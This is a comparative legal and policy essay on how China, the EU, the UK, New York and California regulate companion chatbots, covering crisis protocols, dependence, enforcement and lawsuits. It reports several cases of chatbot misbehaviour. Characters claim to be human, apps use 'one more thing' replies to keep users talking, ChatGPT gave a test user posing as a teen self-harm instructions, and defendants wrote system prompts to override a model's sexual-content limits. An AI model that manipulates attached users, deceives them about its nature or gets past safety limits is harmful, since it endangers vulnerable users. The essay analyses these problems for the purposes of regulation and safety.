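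In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The provider may skip the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Similarly, California's SB 243 requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human.

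A man who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend probably needs no notice under either exception. But a company that relies on them takes a risk, because some characters insist they are human when users ask, and after five hours with one, a reasonable person might begin to wonder whether it is human. A notice costs the company almost nothing, so a cautious company will show one to every user.

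None of these duties clearly prevents the character from contradicting the notice. An app can display an "AI" label while a girlfriend character describes her childhood in Sichuan. This may be harmless for an adult who enjoys the fiction, and requiring every character to stop and correct itself would spoil most of what he is paying for.

### Reminders during a long session

Chinese rules require the provider to remind the user, after two hours of continuous use, to pay attention to how long he has been on the app. The reminder can appear in the dialogue or in a pop-up. Geopolitechs' English wording could mean a single reminder, but City-Yuwa's Japanese translation has one every two hours. On that reading, the man gets reminders at 9 and at 11.

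New York requires providers to repeat every three hours that the user is not communicating with a human, but the notice need not mention the time or suggest a break. California's three-hour reminder must also suggest a break, but the text of SB 243 on LegiScan requires it only for users known to be minors. Singer and Sheehan omit this limit when they compare California's reminder with China's, which makes the two laws look more similar for adults than they are.

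None of the three laws defines continuous use, so a company could restart its timer if the man stops for ten minutes to heat up dinner. Someone who talks all day with short breaks might then never see a reminder.

Evidence from other products suggests that time reminders do little to reduce use. TikTok prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use, which cut their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. In a 2014 study of an online slot machine, Michael Auer and colleagues found that about 1% of sessions that reached 1,000 consecutive games ended when a message appeared at that point, compared with roughly 0.1% before the operator introduced the message. The relative increase was large, but about 99% of these sessions continued. Companион chatbots may differ because a reminder interrupts what feels like a conversation with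 somebody, and users might resent it more or take it more seriously.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminders that a chatbot is not human can hurt the isolated users they are meant to protect. Most people who are attached to a companion already know what it is, and some confide in it precisely because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip. A reminder may make a lonely user feel lonelier by pointing out that the only one who listens to him isn't a person.

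This argument rests on related research rather than a trial of the reminders themselves. One experiment supports part of it. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that people felt more heard after reading AI-written replies than human ones, but felt less heard if they learned that an AI had written them. A reminder may therefore remove some of the comfort without removing the attachment.

Liu Xiaochun, of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the opposite view in Xinhua's report. When users begin to confuse a virtual bond with a real one, Liu wants the system to tell them, "This is a machine, not a real person," and to encourage them to see friends and family. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are mainly concerned with people who are not confused. A user who believes his companion is a woman trapped in a server needs correcting. The man in the example needs someone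 to suggest that he call his brother, and New York's notice does not include that suggestion.

### Noticing dependence

When a Chinese provider discovers that a user shows signs of overdependence or addiction, Article 18 requires it to remind the user conspicuously that the content is AI-generated. The reminder must be "dynamic", which the rules do not define. It probably means the timing should follow the user's behaviour instead of a fixed schedule. Article 10 also requires the provider to be able to warn about overdependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. Neither article requires the provider to end the session or limit the next one.

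The specified reminder fits the problem poorly. The man did cancel on his brother, but not because he thinks the girlfriend is real. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the reminder also comes at the worst moment, because the provider sends it to the users who depend on the companion most. The provider can use its Article 10 duties to tell him something more relevant, such as that he has mentioned cancelling plans three times this week.

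A company can look for dependence in its usage logs or in the conversations. Without anyone reading a message, logs show how often someone opens the app, whether he uses it at four in the morning, and whether he comes back minutes after saying goodbye. Frequency of use seems to be a better guide to dependence than session length. But in the logs, a nurse who works nights will look much like a dependent user. Messages are more informative because only they reveal details such as a user cancelling dinner with his brother, but reading them is more intrusive for the same reason.

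The other four systems do not require a companion provider to look for dependence in an adult. Even for children, California's newest law regulates what the chatbot does rather than requiring the provider to look for dependence. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or from claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. A tester can check for these replies without knowing a particular child's state of mind.

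### Leaving the conversation

Article 19 of the Chinese rules requires providers to offer users a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The December 2025 draft applied this rule only to "emotional companionship services", a term it did not define, but the final version applies it to every service the rules cover.

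The chatbot girlfriend's "one more thing" looks like a breach if "I'm going to bed" counts as a request to exit. The article mentions keywords, so a company could argue that the man never typed the keyword in its terms of service. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, because people say goodbye in many ways. But an app that closed at every mention of leaving would cut off a user whose character is boarding a train in a story. Asking "Do you want to stop?" would solve this if the app asked only once.

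A regulator can enforce this rule much more easily than the ban on emotional manipulation, because it does not have to prove that the user made an unreasonable decision or suffered harm. An inspector can say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies that try to keep him talking, roughly as De Freitas and colleagues did. The benefit to each user may be small, however, since even the most effective reply in their experiment delayed people only briefly. Saving a minute or so per farewell will not end anyone's dependence on the app, but the rule does remove a pressure that many users find unpleasant.

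California and New York have no comparable rule for adults. In the EU and the UK, the man would have to rely on the general law against aggressive commercial practices.

### When a user says he wants to die

Article 13 of the Chinese rules sets out two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must promptly generate soothing replies that encourage him to seek help. If he clearly expresses an intention to harm or kill himself, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. The stronger duty also covers major financial loss, so a provider that discovers a user is sending his savings to a swindler may have to call his emergency contact.

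The man's message may or may not meet Article 13's threshold for the phone call, which is a clear intention or a similar extreme situation. "I want to die" can express a plan or just exhaustion, and a company that fears punishment for a death will call in both cases.

The American laws require less. New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) prohibits AI companions that lack a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements and for referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 helpline. California's SB 243 requires a protocol that keeps the chatbot from generating content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the details of this protocol. Neither state requires the company to contact anybody or to check later whether the user is safe.

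SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law firm ZwillGen infers that simple keyword filters will not be enough. This is sensible advice, because a filter for "kill myself" would miss a man who asks whether his brother would be better off without him. The text only moderately supports ZwillGen's reading, though, because the requirement appears in the section on annual reports to the state, which begin in July 2027. An operator could argue that it governs how companies count cases, not how they detect them.

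EU law has no specific crisis duty for companion chatbots. Article 5 of the AI Act might apply if a manipulative design made suicide reasonably likely, but it does not specify what the app should do when a user is in crisis. The British position is similar. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing by the UK suicide prevention charity, notes that the Online Safety Act contains no measures specific to chatbots. Services covered by the Act must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide, but a chatbot can meet that standard without offering help to a suicidal user. Ofcom does recommend that the largest search services show crisis information when people search for suicide, which could matter for assistants that count as search engines.

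How well referrals work depends on how the provider makes them. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues published a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service that used software to recognise users in crisis. Some users also received a short automated exchange about their reasons for not wanting to contact a crisis service. A few hours later, they were about 23% more likely to report having used one. The trial relied on self-reports and did not measure whether users were safer, but it suggests that chatbots can do better than the bare phone number that New York and California both accept.

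Some users have already tried the services a chatbot would refer them to. Samaritans found that long waits for treatment on the National Health Service push people towards chatbots. Advising someone to seek professional help does little to help him if he has already been on a waiting list for eight months, although he can still speak to someone on a helpline that night.

The last two events of the evening can also happen at once. If the man writes "I want to die, goodbye", Article 19 requires the provider to stop promptly and Article 13 requires it to help. The rules do not specify which duty takes priority. The most natural solution is to end the girlfriend's part in the conversation, keep the helpline on the screen and make the call. A plea from her to stay might keep him talking until help arrives, but it would use his attachment to her, and no one has shown that it would be safe.

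### How safeguards weaken after many messages

The safeguards may work less well at midnight than they did at seven. A language model bases each reply on the company's instructions and the whole conversation so far. The instructions make up much of that text at first, but five hours later they are a small part of it, next to hundreds of messages in which the character has comforted and agreed with him, and the model tends to continue that pattern. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops or condenses the oldest messages, which could include a remark at 7.30 about having nothing left to live for.

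Goutbeek describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. Within two minutes, ChatGPT explained how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it wrote a detailed suicide plan and a note. Goutbeek treats this as evidence that safeguards degrade over a conversation. The timings alone are not enough to establish that, because the first failure came almost at once and the testers might have got the plan earlier if they had asked sooner. OpenAI provided better evidence in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. That October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Companions built on cheaper models may not have improved as much.

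Samaritans points to a related weakness, citing a 2025 study in which Ryan McBain and colleagues compared chatbots with clinicians. The chatbots did well with questions that carried very low or very high suicide risk but were inconsistent with those in the middle range, where people in crisis spend much of their time. The models in the study are now old, so the finding may not apply to current models, but it is a reason to test them.

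A company can have a separate program check the latest messages without taking part in the role-play, so that five hours of affectionate conversation do not affect the result. Neither the Chinese rules nor the New York and California laws require such a check for adults, or tests of how the chatbot behaves late in a conversation. The security assessment under Article 23 of the Chinese rules covers how a provider identifies users in extreme situations but does not mention conversation length, so a provider could pass with a one-message test.

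### The same evening if the user is 16

If the Chinese provider knows that the user is 16, it is not allowed to offer the virtual girlfriend. The user could still talk to a virtual friend in minor mode. At midnight the provider would call a parent or other guardian.

In California, SB 243's duties towards known minors, including a break reminder at 10 p.m., apply until the end of 2026. A new statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, deletes them on 1 January 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. California will apparently not require a break reminder for minors during the six months in between, though companies may keep the old one voluntarily.

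From July, a companion chatbot must by default limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The daily limit prevents a child from getting around the session limit by taking short breaks. It covers only chatbots controlled by the same operator, so a 16-year-old could still spend two hours a day on each of three apps run by different operators. Push notifications are also off by default.

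The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. These measures cover the girlfriend chatbot's expressions of affection and its use of "one more thing" to discourage breaks.

Memory of earlier conversations is off by default for younger children. For those aged 16 and over, the operator may leave memory on if guardrails keep it from weakening the safety measures. The law gives limits on the number of turns in a conversation as an example. This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing safeguards that fail late in a long conversation.

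The new law will also affect adults. Eichen and Leong point out that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Apps will usually receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system, but websites will need other evidence, and under the state's proposed rules a user's own word is not enough. The 40-year-old's chatbot girlfriend could therefore become unavailable at 8 p.m. if the site he uses does not check ages. A law meant for children would then protect him from long sessions more than Chinese law does.

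New York requires the same notices and crisis protocol for teenagers and adults. In the EU, a provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI. That depends partly on who uses it, so providers should be more cautious about skipping the notice for teenagers. The UK's planned breaks for under-18s were not legally binding in December 2026.

### Inferring emotions and protecting privacy

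To respond to a user's despair or dependence, a provider first has to infer it from information about the user. Article 13 of the Chinese rules requires providers to identify the risks users face "on the premise of protecting users' privacy rights and personal information". It gives no guidance on what to do when identifying risks conflicts with protecting privacy.

How much privacy a user loses depends on how the provider responds, and the responses that intrude least also do the least for a user in real danger. A model can answer a sad message gently without the company storing anything about the user's mood. To warn a user about dependence, the company needs a record of their behaviour over weeks. To phone a user's brother, it must know who the user is, have the brother's number, and keep enough of the conversation to justify the call afterwards.

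The consent rule for sensitive training data complicates efforts to improve the detection of suicidal messages. Messages about suicide are the best training data for this, but they contain health information, so a provider must ask people for permission to use them unless another law allows it. Users who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the detector would be trained least on messages like theirs.

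According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, AI can infer emotion from the wording of a text, the sound of a voice, or a person's facial movements, gait and physiological signals. The EU's AI Act counts this as emotion recognition only when it uses biometric data, so its rules on emotion recognition systems can apply to a companion that infers despair from the man's voice but not to one that infers it from his messages. Whoever deploys the voice companion must tell users that it is analysing their emotions. The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

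EU law thus makes it easier for companies to detect emotion from what users write than from how they sound. Yet someone who insists in a slurred voice that he is fine may be in more danger than his words suggest. The exception for safety shows that legislators recognised this problem in schools and workplaces. For companions used at home, the Act does not ban detecting emotion from voice, but it adds compliance costs to a feature that no EU law requires, which gives European companies a reason to leave it out.

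EU privacy law also applies to text conversations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a note that a user seems suicidal is health data, and a company generally needs explicit consent to process it. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. When Facebook introduced software to detect suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the EU. A companion chatbot company can ask for consent at registration, though few people will be thinking about a possible suicidal crisis when they sign up for a virtual girlfriend.

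### False alarms, unsafe contacts and sudden strangers

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion app with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so 88% of its alarms would be false.

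The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Sending a helpline message to 10,000 people who don't need it is a nuisance, though it may reassure a few of them. If the provider calls their contacts instead, 10,000 mothers, husbands or flatmates will hear that someone they love may be about to die, and will learn about a relationship with a chatbot that the user may have kept secret. In Xinhua's report, Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University of China favours a graded approach, with supportive replies for general risks and alerts to contacts in serious cases. Article 13 takes the same approach, which will work only if companies resist treating every ambiguous message as serious.

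The contact may also be the source of the danger. A woman might confide in a companion chatbot because her husband, whom she named as her contact when she registered, hits her. Article 13 makes no exception for such cases, but Adam's Law makes one for children. If an operator determines that a child's threat of suicide is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent, if this does not risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child.

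An operator that doubts its ability to recognise an abusive parent can always use the crisis line, because either action is enough. The exception is weaker when the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then notify a parent where practicable, and that clause does not repeat the condition about danger to the child.

Jeremy Daum objected to having a human suddenly take over a conversation, which the final Chinese rules no longer require. His objection also applies to other interventions that come without warning. If a chatbot girlfriend has been tender for five hours and suddenly replies with a block of official text, the user may feel that she left him just when he told her the truth. With a button that connects him directly to a crisis service, he knows that a person will answer and can choose whether to press it. But some people in danger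 will not press it, and calling a relative against their wishes could save their lives.

Users will also learn what triggers the call. In a 2020 study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber found that 70% had feared the practical consequences of telling them, above all being sent to hospital against their will. A user who knows that a certain statement will prompt a call to his family can avoid making it, and the provider would then have neither a clear statement to act on nor an honest conversation in which to help him. A provider could reduce this risk by explaining at registration what it will do and when, and by letting users change their contact at any time.

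## Who enforces the rules and what happens to companies

Chinese regulators try to prevent harm from companion chatbots by making providers assess the risks at launch and again as the service grows. American law relies mostly on lawsuits after an injury. Regulators in the EU and the UK can act before an injury and impose large fines, but companies do not usually have to send them a safety report before launching a companion chatbot.

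A safety report covers the problems a company expects and may miss how lonely people will actually use the product. A lawsuit comes after a problem has occurred, when a user may already be dead, but the court can make the company hand over internal emails and test results.

### Assessments, filings and app stores in China

Article 22 of the Chinese companion rules requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the CAC's provincial office when:

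- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users;
- there are risks that could affect national security or the public interest; or
- the CAC or another department requires it.

The provider writes the assessment itself. In City-Yuwa's translation, the provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year, and no article requires the office to approve a service before launch. If a provider has not carried out the assessment as required, the office must order a new one and may inspect the company on site. The provider must also file its algorithm under the 2022 recommendation rules, and the regulator checks these filings every year.

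App stores do more to keep unassessed services off the market. Before listing a companion app, a store must check that the provider has completed its assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must attach a warning to it, refuse to list it, suspend it or remove it. Because launching a service triggers an assessment, even a start-up with no users needs one. A companion that runs only on a website avoids the store's check, but its provider must still complete an assessment.

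If a service poses a significant risk or an incident occurs, officials can summon the company's legal representative or a senior manager to a regulatory interview. The company must then fix the problem. A company that itself discovers a major safety risk must limit or suspend the service and keep records of what it did.

Article 30 sets the penalties, but only for violations that no other law or administrative regulation punishes. Officials can issue a warning or public criticism, order the company to correct the problem and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused actual harm. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at about $30,000.

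The CAC set both of these fines at the highest amount it could, rather than by estimating the harm a chatbot can do. In 2021 the State Council limited the fines that ministries can set in their own rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life or health. Other laws allow much larger fines. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for a serious violation. A company therefore risks a far larger fine for training its model on users' confessions without consent than for making the same users dependent.

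### Chinese enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators were acting against companion apps before the rules took effect. Sixth Tone reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned Zhumengdao in June 2025 over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. *Southern Metropolis Daily* reports that Shanghai had removed more than 14,000 "agents" by 26 June. In Chinese chatbot apps, an agent is often just a character with a set name and personality.

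Newspaper reports prompted some of the enforcement. In April and May, *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested several companion apps and found that children could skip the minor mode with one tap. The cyberspace office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district then had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for corrections, and the app had not returned by 21 July. The operator of another app, MoMood, suspended it in May. When reporters tried it again in July, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or emotional counselling. The approaching rules would have required changes to MoMood even without the bad publicity.

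Compliance was uneven when the rules took effect on 15 July. *Beijing Daily* (2026) found AI labels in pale grey text that was barely visible. It also found characters presented as older brothers or guardians under romance tags. The complaints number on the website of Xingye, a companion app made by MiniMax, was out of service. *Southern Metropolis Daily* returned to an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji and found new identity checks, but also sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl.

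On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets included AI characters that produce suggestive content, and its second phase covered how apps check users who enter or leave minor mode, according to *Southern Metropolis Daily*. In August, *Beijing News* (2026) described a girl in her last year of middle school with four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as adult. The adult accounts mostly offered her romantic stories and had no time limit. The app's checks had still not stopped her five weeks after the rules took effect, though one case does not show how many children evade them.

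These reports describe removals, summonses and corrections rather than fines under Article 30. They mainly concern sexual content, labels and children, which inspectors can check quickly. There is much less evidence of action against emotional dependence, although *Beijing Daily* found a possible case. After more than ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, a message said the character had recorded new secrets. Reading them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan, and a record of the character's declaration of love cost 200. An inspector could ask MiniMax whether it tested how such offers affect users who are attached to a character. Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, told the newspaper that these game-like sales fall outside the licensing and anti-addiction rules for games.

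### Alien Chat and criminal liability

The heaviest punishments in China came from criminal law. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeals court upheld prison sentences of four years and 18 months for two men behind Alien Chat, a companion app. *Beijing News* describes the ruling as final. Chinese media call the case the country's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over obscene content.

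The *Yangtse Evening Post*'s account of the appeal (2026) summarises the trial court's findings. In 2023 the defendants connected the app to an overseas language model and wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to overcome the model's limits on sexual content. They promoted popular characters in a ranking and rewarded the users who created them. The app gained 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (roughly $500,000). Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The chats classified as obscene involved 141 of the 150 users.

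The trial court had convicted the men of producing obscene material for profit. The appeals court changed the offence to producing and disseminating it, but did not change the sentences. The wording matters for companion chatbots because each conversation was between one user and a machine. If sending a reply to the user who asked for it counts as dissemination, providers have little protection even when a chat is private.

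A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained why a developer can count as the producer of what a user requests. *Legal Daily* reports that the court sentenced six people who had built a sex chatbot by overriding a model's safety limits to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, added that courts should distinguish public distribution from closed conversations when sentencing, and allow for how easily AI produces large numbers of images.

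Both cases concerned people who had deliberately disabled safeguards, so neither shows that a company commits a crime whenever a determined user gets past its filters. The cases also don't show that the companion rules are working, because the conduct predated them and the courts applied ordinary criminal law.

### Private suits, attorneys general and the FTC

California's SB 243 lets a person who has suffered an actual injury from a violation sue the operator. The court can order the operator to change its conduct and pay the greater of the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. A user who merely sees that a required notice is missing probably can't sue. The statute leaves open how to count violations, so an operator whose chatbot fails to refer a user to a crisis service on ten nights might have committed one violation or ten.

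Product liability is older and covers more. It lets injured people sue over a product's defective design or a missing warning, even if the company broke no law on chatbots. The plaintiff must usually persuade the court that software is a product, and must show that the defect caused the injury. Causation is especially difficult to prove after a suicide, which courts have traditionally treated as the person's own act. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars companies from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Yuyao court reached a similar position under criminal law.

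State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured user. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that violates the state's companion law. Others rely on general consumer law, as Kentucky did in January 2026 when it sued Character.AI's developer for allegedly exposing children to harm.

The FTC opened its September 2025 inquiry under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study. The study can lead to a report but not directly to a fine. Such studies can take years. The FTC began one on social media and video services in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024. The agency could open a separate case if the companies' answers revealed a violation, but it generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can do so if the company later breaks an FTC order or violates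 certain rules, such as those on children's data.

### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a Character.AI persona. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. Google remained in the case because of its alleged role in developing the technology.

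In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and those of several other families. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other companies therefore learned that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but they learned little about which safeguards would have been enough.

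Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage psychological dependence, through features such as memory and constant validation, and released it without adequate testing. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

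If both figures are right, the system detected the danger and repeatedly offered the kind of referral that California and New York now require. The dispute is then partly about whether a referral is enough when the conversation continues. Product liability can also apply to companies that companion chatbot laws might not cover. The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and contributed to their son's death, but not that it is a companion chatbot.

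### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech against government restriction, including court-awarded damages. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. If a chatbot's replies have the same protection, many claims about what it told a user will fail.

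Character.AI made this argument in Garcia. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

The argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot replies relies on the interests of developers and users, so the machine doesn't need rights of its own. Developers choose how a model should respond, much as game designers decide how a character will react, and the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected. Users have an interest in reading the replies. If the replies had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

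On the other side, no person chose the particular sentence a user received, and the company often cannot predict it. A song is also the same for every listener, while a companion chatbot replies to someone who has just said that he wants to die, so its reply looks more like conduct towards a particular person. But counsellors' conversations are personal too, and courts have not treated them as unprotected speech for that reason.

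Even if chatbot output counts as speech, some of the companion laws would survive. Courts usually allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts, which supports requiring notices that the chatbot is an AI. A time limit is easier to defend than a ban on declarations of love, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. Washington's restrictions on excessive praise and romantic talk with minors are the most vulnerable to challenge, since an official has to read the words to decide whether the company broke the law. Conway's distinction between design and ideas works well for a missing age check but less well for sycophancy, which is a design choice that users encounter only as words.

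### Federal attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order depends on courts or Congress to overturn them.

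The order's exception for child safety covers only its proposals for a federal law. Washington's list of manipulative techniques protects minors, so it would probably qualify. New York's notices and crisis protocol fit the exception less well because they also apply to adults. If Congress copied the exception, companies could argue that the federal law overrode New York's protection for adults. If they succeeded, an adult in a crisis would again depend on product liability, assuming that Congress left it intact.

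### Regulators' cases in Europe

The best-known EU penalty against a companion chatbot company came under privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika that month, though its chief executive denied a connection. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had no effective age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors.

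The Garante did not have to show that Replika made anyone dependent, which made the case easier. But a company could correct all three faults without changing the companion itself. Fines for breaching Article 5 of the AI Act have been available since August 2025, and a case under that article would test whether the companion's design is legal.

The main British case is similarly narrow. Early in 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, had highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom also investigated X over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok, but it could not open a similar inquiry into the separate Grok app because of the gap in the Online Safety Act. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says that once providers are fully covered, they will face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying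 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Actual fines can be far smaller. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a site that creates fake nude images £50,000 for lacking age checks.

The EU is also moving closer to the American system. A new directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and allows people to claim for medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A user who develops a depressive illness might use it to claim against a companion chatbot company, but sadness or attachment would not be enough.

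### The maximum penalties for one company

The table uses the example of a hypothetical company that earns $500 million a year worldwide, including $100 million in China, all from one companion app. The figures are based on a euro being worth $1.15 and a pound $1.30, and on each law applying to the company.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companion rules | 200,000 yuan | About $30,000 |
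| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 5% of revenue, if worldwide revenue counts | $25 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of revenue, whichever is higher | About $40 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher | About $17 million |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | €20 million or 4% of revenue, whichever is higher | $23 million |
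| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher | $50 million |
| New York companion law | $15,000 a day for a year | About $5.5 million |
| California SB 243 | $1,000 each for 100,000 users who prove an injury from one violation | $100 million, with no overall cap |

The company earns $30,000, the maximum Chinese fine, in about half an hour, so the fine alone would not deter it, but a suspension would. If officials closed the Chinese service for a month, the company would lose about $8.3 million in revenue, nearly 280 times the maximum fine. It would also lose some customers for good, because people who talk to a companion every night will look for another one. A ban on new registrations would cost less at first, but an app that loses users each month would gradually shrink without new ones.

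Officials can threaten to suspend a chatbot service without holding a trial over each damaged friendship. This gives them considerable influence over how companies meet vague duties, such as the ban on excessive catering to users. But a suspension also hurts users who depend on the chatbot.

### Why Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed their agents

Tencent closed the agent feature in Yuanbao on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. NetEase shut down its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July. The companies gave business reasons. Doubao cited a "product function adjustment" and NetEase a normal adjustment, but given the dates, the new rules very likely played a part.

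Because of the rules, a company might close more than it had to. Someone who works on AI content safety told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the large companies withdrew the features because they had not yet completed new security assessments. Zhang Linghan told the same newspaper that users had created too many agents to check one by one. An agent built for work could become a companion through its memory of past conversations. In *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University also linked the closures to long-term memory and assigned personas.

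Wang Zhiyuan disagrees about the main cause, treating the rules as the trigger and weak finances as the underlying reason in *What Will Pay for AI Companions?* (2026). MiniMax earned about $5 per paying user from its companion apps Xingye and Talkie, compared with $56 from Hailuo, its AI tool for creative work. Monthly iPhone downloads of ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang fell from 2.64 million to 610,000, and Xingye's fell from 4.86 million to 930,000. Maoxiang's decline began in the second half of 2025, before the CAC published its draft at the end of December, so the rules can't have started it.

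One of Wang's arguments is weaker. Wang states that removing agents hardly affected how much people used Doubao, but the essay appeared on 6 July, nine days before the removal, so this claim can only be a forecast.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, where they could still create characters, and MiniMax kept Xingye open. Under the same rules, apps that depend on companionship stayed open, while assistants with other sources of income dropped the feature. The law probably determined when they dropped it, but they probably did so rather than pay for compliance because companions add little value to a general-purpose chatbot. The result might have been different if enforcement had been stricter or the feature had earned more money.

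On 15 July *Beijing News* counted 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints site. One person, who claimed to be a minor, had paid for a virtual companion that an app later restricted without notice. The rules require providers to announce the end of a service in advance, or promptly afterwards if that is impossible. They do not specify refunds when a character remains available but is no longer allowed to flirt.

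### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and did so the following month. The law did not require this, since SB 243, signed two weeks earlier, was not yet in force and allows minors to use companion chatbots. The company was facing several families' lawsuits, questions from regulators and the GUARD Act, which senators had introduced the day before. Liability probably mattered more than any particular rule, since each new injury to a child could lead to another lawsuit.

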